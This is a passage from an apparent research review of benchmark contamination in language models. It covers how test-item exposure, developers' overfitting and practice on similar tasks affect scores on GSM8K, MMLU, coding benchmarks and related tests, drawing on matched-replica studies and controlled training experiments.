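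The small gaps don't rule out some effect of exposure. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of GSM1k, so it had few errors left to correct. If the two sets are equally hard, exposure could have removed up to about 30% of its errors on GSM8K without producing a gap distinguishable from chance. That would add only two percentage points to its score, but about 0.4 in log-odds. If GSM1k is the easier set, the effect could be larger.

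### Overfitting without exposure

To see whether memorisation explained the gaps, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems:

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the fragments *x*ᵢ of the text, each given the fragments before it, and *c* is the number of characters. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). The abstract calls this figure *r*², but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself. If the analysis is right, one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

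Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model built on Mistral, had a gap of 7.2 points but assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models, whose public training data includes a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a high probability but had almost no gap. A gap can also arise when developers train on problems that resemble a benchmark's, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. The gap therefore measures overfitting in general, and exposure to the benchmark is one cause of it.

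### Did the GSM1k gap widen?

Readers can use the study's results table to compare gaps by release date for several model lines, though the study doesn't make this comparison. The researchers also ran every model with an alternative prompt whose worked examples don't come from GSM8K. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, from the oldest model to the newest.

| Models | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
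|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 2.5, 5.4 | 1.4, 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B | 0.8, 1.1 | −1.3, −3.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, v0.2 | 2.5, 0.9 | −1.1, 2.7 |
| Phi-1.5, Phi-2, Phi-3-mini-4k | 5.1, 6.3, 4.0 | 5.0, 3.4, 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | 0.9, 0.2 | −1.7, −1.2 |

The smaller Llama models come closest to showing a widening gap, with an increase of 2.9 percentage points under the standard prompt. But the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the increase disappears under the alternative prompt. It also disappears when the gap is measured in log-odds, where it is 0.22 for both models under the standard prompt. The newer model scored 50% on GSM8K and the older one 14%, and the same gap in log-odds equals more percentage points near 50% than near 14%.

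The gap doesn't widen consistently in any of the other model lines either. This is fairly good evidence against a large increase in overfitting to GSM8K up to mid-2024, when the researchers ran their tests, but it doesn't rule out an increase of two or three points between generations.

The prompt can change the results far more than that. One DeepSeek mathematics model solved 18.7% of GSM8K under the standard prompt and 76.0% under the alternative one, and its gap went from −3.1 to 6.4 points. The automatic marking counts correct answers as wrong if they are in an unexpected format, so part of a gap may reflect formatting.

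GSM1k also works as a clean test only for a limited time. The researchers promised to publish it by June 2025, and a model trained after publication may have both sets in its training data. The gap between its scores on the two sets would then shrink even if its exposure to GSM8K had grown.

### MMLU-CF and its hidden half

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement for MMLU that they call contamination-free. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and had GPT-4o rate their difficulty from 0 to 9. Almost a third of MMLU's questions had scored below 4, so the researchers aimed for an average of about 6. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the answer options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices".

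GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test. Because the new test is harder by design, this gap of 14.6 points is not an estimate of overfitting. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with the three changes added in turn, which shows where the points went:

- GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the new questions before any changes, 8.2 points below its MMLU score. Harder questions and exposure to MMLU could both contribute, and the scores don't separate them.
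- Rewording and shuffling lowered the score by another 1.9 points.
- The "None of the other choices" option took off the last 4.5, probably because it makes a question harder for anyone.

Rewording and shuffling should make little difference to a model that understands the question, so the 1.9-point drop may reflect exposure to the original questions, which were on the web before Zhao and colleagues collected them. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 2.5 points from the same two changes, so there is no sign that the newer model depended more on familiar wording.

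The full gaps between MMLU and MMLU-CF don't widen steadily with release date either.

| Models, oldest first | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-72B | 15.8, 18.6, 13.7 |
| Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B) | 16.7, 13.1, 17.3, 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 13.2, 16.1, 14.6 |

From Llama 3 to Llama 3.3, the MMLU score rose by 4.3 points while the MMLU-CF score stayed the same, but this is not good evidence of growing overfitting because the scores may not come from matching runs. Llama 3.1's MMLU score comes from a run in which the model could reason before answering, unlike its MMLU-CF score. Llama 3.3's MMLU score is almost identical to Llama 3.1's and may come from a similar run.

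The design of MMLU-CF allows a much better test. Its 20,000 questions are split into a public half and a private half of similar difficulty and subject matter. Before publication, 96% of the differences between a model's scores on the two halves were below one point. If later models do better on the public half, difficulty can't be the reason, because earlier models scored about the same on both. With 10,000 questions in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points, so a two-point advantage would be unlikely to arise by chance. The private half stays uncontaminated only if developers don't train on the questions that evaluators send to their models. Zhang and colleagues worried about the same risk, so they held back a few extra problems when they sent GSM1k to commercial models.

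### New tests without a matched original

Developers often replace an ageing test with a harder one, and models then score lower. Cognition's coding benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter grading than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. These drops are much larger than the gaps on GSM1k, but Cognition made the test harder on purpose.

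Score gaps also widened between models that were close together on the old version. GPT-6 Astra led the coding model SWE-2 by 3.3 points on version 1.1 and by 18.9 on version 2.0. SWE-2 may have been overfitted to the older version, or it may be worse at large tasks. The same ambiguity applies to scores on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommends as a successor to that benchmark.

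*LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) describes a program that turned scientific papers, news articles and software manuals from one week of July 2023 into 6,899 reading questions. No model trained before that week can have seen the passages, so prior exposure can't have raised its score. But no older set of questions is known to be equally difficult, so the score doesn't measure how much exposure raised the model's results on older tests.

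### New mathematics contests

Mathematics contests come closer to a natural replica of an old test. The organisers of AIME write new problems every year to roughly the same specification, and evaluators can test models before the problems have had time to spread. Human contestants' results also give some idea of whether one year's problems were harder than another's.

The main weakness is the small number of problems. AIME has 30 a year, so a model that solves 70% of them has a standard error of about eight points for one year and twelve for the difference between two years. That is far too few problems to detect a gap that grows from two points to eight. Reducing the standard error of the difference to two points would take about a thousand old problems and a thousand new ones.

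Testing more models averages out luck in individual models' answers, but not luck in which problems are on the test. The comparison of AIME 2025 with MATH-500 described earlier used 90 models, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and those may suit newer models better for reasons unrelated to exposure.

### MaxxBench and altered coding tasks

Writing a large coding task from scratch takes much longer than writing an arithmetic problem. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, therefore alters 89 existing tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. It changes each task's requirements or starting code, along with its reference solution and tests. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, such small changes sharply lowered many agents' scores.

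That study repeated the comparison with two models, testing the original and altered tasks under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are too large to blame on chance, but chance could explain the 2.5-point difference between them.

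Exposure through ordinary web pages is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI notes that the company Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the relevant software projects, so a crawl of those projects would not find them. The models could still have learned from the benchmark's own files or from other agents' attempts. The researchers who repeated the test call the pattern "benchmaxxing", by which they mean optimising a model towards a benchmark without training on its items.

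### Do altered tasks measure something else?

Scores can drop on altered tasks without contamination or overfitting. The changed requirement gives the agent one more thing to get right, and an agent that has never seen the original task may still miss it. If agents handled the rest of the task as well as before but overlooked the change 18% of the time, the DeepSeek model would score 62% and the Kimi model 69%, very close to the measured results. Lapses of attention therefore explain the two scores about as well as overfitting does.

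Some researchers treat this adaptability as a separate ability. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 198 starting states from 111 tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. In each, an earlier agent has submitted its work as complete, but the hidden tests still fail. The new agent receives the original request with no hint of what is wrong. Because the request is unchanged, a remembered solution would still be useful, so poor results would suggest that the agent struggled with the starting state rather than that its memory was outdated.

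Researchers could separate the two explanations for MaxxBench by writing new tasks, altering them in the same ways, and testing agents on both versions before publishing either. If scores on the unpublished tasks also fell by 13 to 16 points, familiarity with DeepSWE would not be needed to explain the MaxxBench drop. If they fell by only five, most of the MaxxBench drop would come from familiarity.

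Researchers can also examine how agents fail on altered tasks. An agent that meets the original requirement instead of the altered one may be recalling the old task. Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to do this when it kept following the old hidden rule in a Terminal-Bench task that Schaeffer and Räuker had edited. This evidence is weaker when the old requirement was also a convention, because an agent may follow the convention by default.

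Even if overfitting explains the whole drop on MaxxBench, comparing two models from different developers can't show whether overfitting is growing. Adding Kimi K3 would help, since it shares its pre-training with K3.1 Pro. If Kimi K3's score fell by only a few points on the altered tasks, the newer model's post-training would be the likely cause of its larger drop. A similar fall in both models would be harder to interpret, because K3.1 Pro may be better at following unusual instructions, which would shrink its drop and could hide an increase in overfitting.

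## Experiments that control what a model has seen

Researchers can separate exposure from difficulty by controlling what goes into the training data. They train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the data includes certain test items, then test both on those items. Difficulty cancels out because the items are the same, so the difference in score is the effect of exposure. Unlike corpus searches and recall tests, these experiments can measure *g*, the chance in the earlier score formula that exposure turns a wrong answer into a right one.

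Each comparison needs at least two training runs, so researchers use small models or add the test items only in a late stage of training that takes little compute. The results are good evidence of how exposure affects scores, but the exact sizes of the effects don't carry over to commercial models.

### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) used tasks that a model can solve reliably only if it has seen the answer. Each task contains a database query or short Python program with one value missing, along with an arbitrary key and four candidate values. A private list pairs the key with the correct value, which the model cannot work out from the task. A separate program inserts the value the model chooses, runs the code on hidden data and checks the output.

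Singh made 2,048 families of tasks, each with an original version, a reworded version and a version with renamed tables or fields. For each model and programming language, Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Each adapter was trained on the answers to a different half of the families, so for every family, one adapter had been trained on the answer and the other had not. The two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, gave 589,824 answers in total. The table shows accuracy on the original versions and the share of misses that exposure corrected, which is calculated from Singh's figures.

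| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect, points | Misses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.22 | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.20 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.66 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.26 | 6% |

All four effects are well outside the range of chance. They remain at 3.21 to 10.31 points after rewording and 2.80 to 5.60 points after tables or fields are renamed. Rewriting a test therefore doesn't reliably remove the effect of exposure. This weakens one interpretation of the finding that post-cutoff decay disappeared on reworded LiveCodeBench problems, because a model may still benefit from exposure after the wording changes.

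The effect sizes are a poor guide to the effects on ordinary benchmarks. Without exposure, these models could only guess, whereas a model can solve many items on a real mathematics test without having seen them. Each answer also appeared 32 times in each of two formats during training, far more often than most test items appear in a web corpus. But Singh scaled the adapters to 28–44% of their trained strength, which probably made the effects smaller. The scaling and the randomness of the models' answers differed across the table's four rows, so we can't tell from them whether the larger model gains more from exposure.

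### How many copies it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch and varied how often the training data contained each test question. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, left 10,000 out of training, and inserted the rest at random positions in the training data. The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal" because the developers of the Chinchilla model found that it makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

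| Model size | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies corrected about 10% of the smallest model's errors and 32% of the largest model's. The largest model gained more even though it trained on 13 times as much text as the smallest, which made the four copies a much smaller share of its data. This is better evidence that *g* grows with model size than the earlier comparisons of Llama 2 models or of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, because here the researchers controlled the exposure. If newer models are larger, the exposure effect could grow even if the number of copies stays the same.

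Models need to see many more copies of a test problem to score higher when they have to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with full solutions. The models' scores hardly changed with up to about ten copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training data, which no developer is likely to reach by accident.

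When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, their models solved almost none of them. LeakScale's effects persisted after rewording, probably because its reworded tasks still contain the key and the model only has to pick one of four values. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution and could barely do any mathematics without contamination. A larger model might learn a method from the same solutions and apply it to the reworded problems.

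### Signs of exposure without a higher score

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model finds the text of the correct solutions more probable. They fitted the curve

loss = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and α describe how quickly the loss falls as *C* grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Without contamination, *E* was 3.59. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models already had a loss below that. By this measure, one copy was worth more than any amount of extra training on clean text.

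But the same models' scores barely improved until each model had seen far more than ten copies of the test. Detection methods based on the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's text, like the one the GSM1k study used for GSM8K, can therefore find clear signs of exposure that has little or no effect on the score.

Longer answers also make memorisation less useful. If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each next token correctly, it will reproduce a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time, but a 1,000-token solution almost never. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores fell as solutions got longer. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1. This roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

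Moving from multiple-choice tests to tests with long answers may therefore have reduced the benefit of each copy. This doesn't apply if the model has memorized just a short final answer and is graded only on that answer.

### Forgetting

A model can also forget test items it saw early in training. Bordt and colleagues gave a 124-million-parameter model all the copies of the test questions early in training, then continued with new text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When they instead continued by repeating the same 100 million tokens, the model kept some of its advantage on the questions it had seen, so forgetting depends on new text as well as more training.

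They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training, which raised scores by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. About two points remained on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and no significant gain remained on the other two.

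Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. An update made at step *s* has shrunk by step *t* to the fraction

(1 − γ₍ₛ₊₁₎λ) × (1 − γ₍ₛ₊₂₎λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product shrank. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat it as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too expensive to retrain. It suggests that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. But they had to assume a value for Llama's weight decay, and early text can still affect a model indirectly, by changing what it learns later.

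*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, with one and eight billion parameters, and randomly assigned how often each test item appeared. The one-billion-parameter model had not memorised the items by the end of training when all the copies came in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread evenly. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, questions spread throughout training had the largest effect. Both results suggest that benchmark items in ordinary web text are harder for a model to forget than a single early leak, because copies keep appearing until the end of training.

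### Dose and model size

Wei and colleagues found that a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks for models trained on 100 billion tokens. When models were trained on 500 billion tokens with the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker on nearly all tasks. Bordt and colleagues also found that more training data weakened the effect of copies in their smallest model. Twelve copies raised its scores by 18 points when it was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but had no detectable effect at 300 tokens per parameter.

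*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why leaked tests matter so much in some experiments and so little in others. A model memorises a test if it has enough capacity (parameters) and enough incentive, meaning that memorising the test noticeably reduces its training loss. The incentive depends on the dose, defined as the test's share of the training tokens. A few copies of a test can therefore have a large effect in a small corpus but may have none in a much larger one.

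### What longer training means for newer models

Developers now train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B used 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter, and OLMo-7B used about 350. Judging by these ratios alone, newer models should gain less from leaked tests.

But the dose also depends on the number of copies. The test problems in MATH contain about 1.4 million tokens. The table compares a hypothetical older model with three possible successors.

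| Model | Training tokens | Copies of MATH | Dose, tokens per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 trillion | 10 | 14 |
| Newer, same number of copies | 10 trillion | 10 | 1.4 |
| Newer, copies grow with the data | 10 trillion | 100 | 14 |
| Newer, copies grow faster | 10 trillion | 300 | 42 |

The second row fits a developer that adds text without benchmark items or removes extra copies. The third row fits a developer that adds more web crawls of the same kind. The fourth is plausible for a test that came out shortly before the older model's cutoff and became popular afterwards. If the newer model is also larger, it learns more from the same dose, so its exposure effect could grow even in the third row.

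More training alone therefore doesn't determine whether contamination bends a trend upwards or downwards. Copies of a test that has been public for many years may well make up a shrinking share of training data, because most of them already exist while training corpora keep growing. For a newer test, that share is more likely to rise. So contamination is more likely to rise in a benchmark's first few years and then level off or fall than to increase steadily with the benchmark's age.

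Dilution was also almost certainly incomplete in at least one commercial model, since Baidu's ERNIE base model wrote out 96% of HumanEval.

### Effects that return after post-training

All the experiments on forgetting tested models straight after pre-training, but nearly all the models in trend lines have also gone through post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that post-training can bring back an effect of contamination that seemed to have disappeared. They continued the pre-training of four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP. This contamination raised scores at first, but by the end of the continued pre-training the contaminated and clean versions did about equally well.

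They then post-trained both versions on the same clean data, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The contaminated version usually pulled ahead again, by roughly two to four percentage points. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a single gap of that size could be due to chance, and the error bars don't account for differences between training runs. However, the gap appears in most of the models and on both benchmarks, which strengthens the evidence.

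After training on worked solutions, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning turns leaked items into more general skill. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for that, because a model that remembers a GSM8K problem may recognise the altered version. HumanEval is a better check because its problems are separate from MBPP's.

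Post-training does not always strengthen the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems raised the loss on its test solutions in models that had seen more than ten copies of them. These models were much smaller and had memorised the solutions almost word for word. Fine-tuning seems to have overwritten some of what they had memorised.

If Kocyigit and Yildirim's result holds for larger models, more post-training on mathematics and programming could increase the exposure effect even among models that saw the same test items equally often in pre-training. Developers have greatly expanded this kind of post-training since 2024, so it could make the trend in scores steeper even if web corpora had become no more contaminated.

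### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

These experiments mostly used exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data for semantic duplicates, which share a test item's content but not its wording. They found the closest matches with a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then had a language model judge those matches. Every MBPP item and 76% of the Codeforces items had at least one semantic duplicate. The filters that developers describe in their reports would have removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

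The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on their own duplicates of half the items in three benchmarks. MuSR consists of questions about short stories, and answering them takes several steps of reasoning. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on the kind of rewording that helped most on the duplicated half. The last column shows results on a related test, included to check whether the model had improved in general.

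| Benchmark | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Accuracy rose by about 22 points on both halves of MuSR. It barely changed on the related test, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing there, so a real improvement might not have shown up. In the MBPP experiment, the model also improved on HumanEval, which suggests that it had learned some Python that is useful elsewhere. Its ZebraLogic score hardly improved, and one way of rewording the puzzles lowered the score by more than eight points.

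Matched replicas would miss the kind of gain seen on MuSR. If training on some items raises scores equally on the items left out, a model will do just as well on newly written items of the same kind, leaving no gap between old and new. The small gaps on GSM1k are therefore compatible with a large gain from training on GSM8K-like problems. Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. The model has become better at MuSR questions, but its score may be a weaker measure of reasoning in general.

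Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and trained three models on data with that rate of MuSR duplicates. This raised accuracy on the other half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training. The rate is probably too high for MuSR, because Olmo 3's data contains no natural duplicates of it, and MBPP's short, common programming tasks are unusually easy to duplicate. The added examples made up 5% of the data, and the models were trained on them ten times. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap came from a fall in the clean model's score late in training.

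The researchers suggest that growth in this soft contamination explains part of the rise in reasoning scores. They searched only one developer's data for one generation of models, so their results can't show growth. Running the same search on the data for earlier Olmo models would test for it directly.

### Models trained up to different years

*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test of the date effect itself. It uses eight four-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2017 to 2024. The models have the same design and training method, but each learned from web text from a different year. If leaked test items raise scores, models should do better on a benchmark once their training text includes pages from after the benchmark's release.

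Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built the models, described in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, so that economists could test forecasts without the outcome being in the model's training data. Su and colleagues describe the models as trained on separate years of text, but Kelly and colleagues describe one stream of text in date order, with a copy of the model saved at the end of each year. On that account, the 2024 model was also trained on the text from earlier years and has had more training than the earlier models. Comparing early and late models directly would not separate the effect of that extra training from the effect of exposure.

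Su and colleagues dealt with general improvement by using staggered difference-in-differences, a method economists use when a policy starts at different times in different places. Here the "policy" is a benchmark's release. By the researchers' dating, ARC came out first, in 2018, followed by HellaSwag and WinoGrande in 2019, PIQA in 2020 and MMLU in 2021. Written as an equation, the method is

result = item effect + year effect + δ·public + error

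The item effect measures how hard each item is, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all the benchmarks equally. "Public" is 1 if the benchmark was out by the model's year and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 2021 model beats the 2020 model by two points on ARC and by five points on MMLU. ARC was public in both years, so its two-point gain counts as general improvement. The other three points on MMLU are the estimated effect of MMLU's release.

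The researchers found no gain after release. The models assigned slightly lower probability to the correct answers, and the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones did not change detectably (*p* = 0.34). On the one-third of items whose probability varied most between years, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### What the comparison could miss

This method can miss score inflation that keeps growing after a benchmark's release, which is the kind that matters most for trends. In the hypothetical example below, exposure adds one point a year to scores on both an old test from 2018 and a newer one from 2021.

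| Model year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation on old test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Inflation on newer test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The equation compares 2018 to 2020, when only the old test was public, with all the other years. The average difference between the two tests is 2.0 points in those years and 2.4 in the others, so the estimate of δ is −0.4. The estimate is slightly negative even though exposure raised every score after release. From 2021 onwards, scores on both tests inflate at the same rate, so the year effect absorbs the growth, as a stitched index would.

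A second check makes this explanation less likely. In the example, the old test pulls ahead of the newer one from 2018 to 2020. But Su and colleagues report that results on ARC, PIQA and MMLU followed the same pattern from year to year, despite the benchmarks' different release dates. They don't say how large a difference between the patterns they could have detected, so a small growing effect remains possible.

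A search of 55 billion tokens of the web text found runs of 13 words shared with about 2% to 3% of the test items. Most matches were with source pages such as WikiHow articles, not with pages that gave the questions and answers. The models did no better on these items in years with more matches. The search covered only a small sample of the available text, so it can't rule out copies elsewhere.

The result fits the experiments on dilution. The last of the eight models had up to 250 tokens of training text per parameter, well into the range where Bordt and colleagues found that a few copies stop mattering. The training text also came from FineWeb, a collection of filtered, deduplicated web pages. A commercial developer might add code repositories, purchased data or model-written text, any of which could contain more test items.

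The eight models are also small and fairly weak. The 2024 version answers 35% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing and 55% for Google's similar-sized Gemma 3. Larger models need fewer copies to memorise an item, so they might show an effect that these do not. All the benchmarks in the comparison are multiple-choice, and none tests programming or competition mathematics.

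The most serious gap is that Su and colleagues tested the models without any post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models also looked clean at that stage, and their advantage returned only after further training on clean data. Kelly and colleagues have published the yearly models, so researchers could give each one the same clean post-training and repeat the comparison. A gain that appeared only then would mean that later web text inflates scores in a way that tests of base models can't detect.

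## Other reasons newer models do better on old tests

Newer models can do better on an old test without having seen any of its items. Their developers may have used more computing power or better training methods, or trained them more on the kind of task the test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called the last of these "training on the test task" and tried to measure how much of newer models' advantage it explains in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

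The term covers any use of knowledge about a test's task during training. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 added instructions with example answers to their pre-training data, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of theirs to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta took a less direct approach with Gemma and Llama 3, using benchmark results to choose between different mixtures of training data. None of these practices requires including test items in the training data, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard them as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

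### Models trained before and after November 2023

The researchers tested 56 open base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to describe these practices at about that time. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = α·max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + error

Here *C* is the pre-training compute, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c* marks the amount of compute below which models score no better than guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage over older models with the same compute.

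The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the advantage was within about half a point of zero on both tests. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, as we would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

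Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same kinds of task, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference disappeared. The main pattern also held for 36 chat models, although the initial gap was smaller.

Grouping the models by training language instead of release date produced a similar pattern. Models trained on English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and that lead also disappeared after equal fine-tuning. The two groupings overlap a lot, but the result suggests that release date matters here mainly because developers gave newer models more practice.

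These results concern the score a model gets for its compute. A trend line also includes the growth in compute, so the results don't imply that newer models had stopped improving. In a second analysis, the researchers separated the effect of practice from everything else that changed with date. Newer models' remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is less precise, so other causes, including exposure, could have given newer models up to about six points on that test.

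### ARC and HellaSwag in two formats

To test whether newer models had memorised test items, the researchers gave models the same questions in two formats. In the cloze format, standard for ARC and HellaSwag, the evaluator shows only the question and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, standard for MMLU, the evaluator lists the options with letters and the model picks one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models of equal compute, in percentage points.

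| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. MMLU shows the same contrast, with a gap of 6.8 points in its usual format and 0.8 in the cloze format.

If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in the cloze format too, because memorising an answer makes it a more probable continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models' lead on MMLU probably comes from being better at multiple-choice questions, rather than from memorising answers or knowing more.

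This is good evidence, but a model could also memorise the letter of the correct option. Exam questions often circulate online with lettered options and an answer key, and a model that had learned "B" this way would gain only in the multiple-choice format. Evaluators could check for this by shuffling the options, since a memorised letter would no longer help but general practice with the format still would. The comparison also leaves out GSM8K, where the newer models' lead was largest and the model has to write out its own answer.

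### Can equal fine-tuning hide memorised items?

The disappearance of the gap is weaker evidence for practice if equal fine-tuning also cancels the effect of memorised items. It could do so, for example, by raising scores, which leaves fewer errors for exposure to correct. But this is unlikely to hide an effect as large as the 19-point lead on GSM8K. Suppose two models would both score 30% without exposure, and exposure lifts the newer one to 49%. Exposure has then corrected 27% of the newer model's errors. If fine-tuning raised both models' accuracy without exposure to 55%, and the newer model still remembered the items, exposure would correct the same share of its errors and add 12 points, nearly four times the standard error in the researchers' analysis.

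Fine-tuning could also make a model forget test items, as it seemed to do in the small, heavily contaminated models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH. The same fine-tuning improved predictions on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 conditions, so the models were apparently still learning some mathematics. Fine-tuning models equally could therefore make an advantage from heavy exposure to the test look like an advantage from practice.

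In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment with larger models and only five copies, clean fine-tuning instead brought back a faded contamination effect of roughly two to four points. With supervised fine-tuning, the kind Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, the excess gain on the leaked mathematics test was larger in bigger models. This experiment is probably the better guide to models with light, accidental exposure, and it suggests that equal fine-tuning would tend to reveal memorised items rather than hide them. But two to four points is within the margin of error for GSM8K, so the main study could have missed such an effect.

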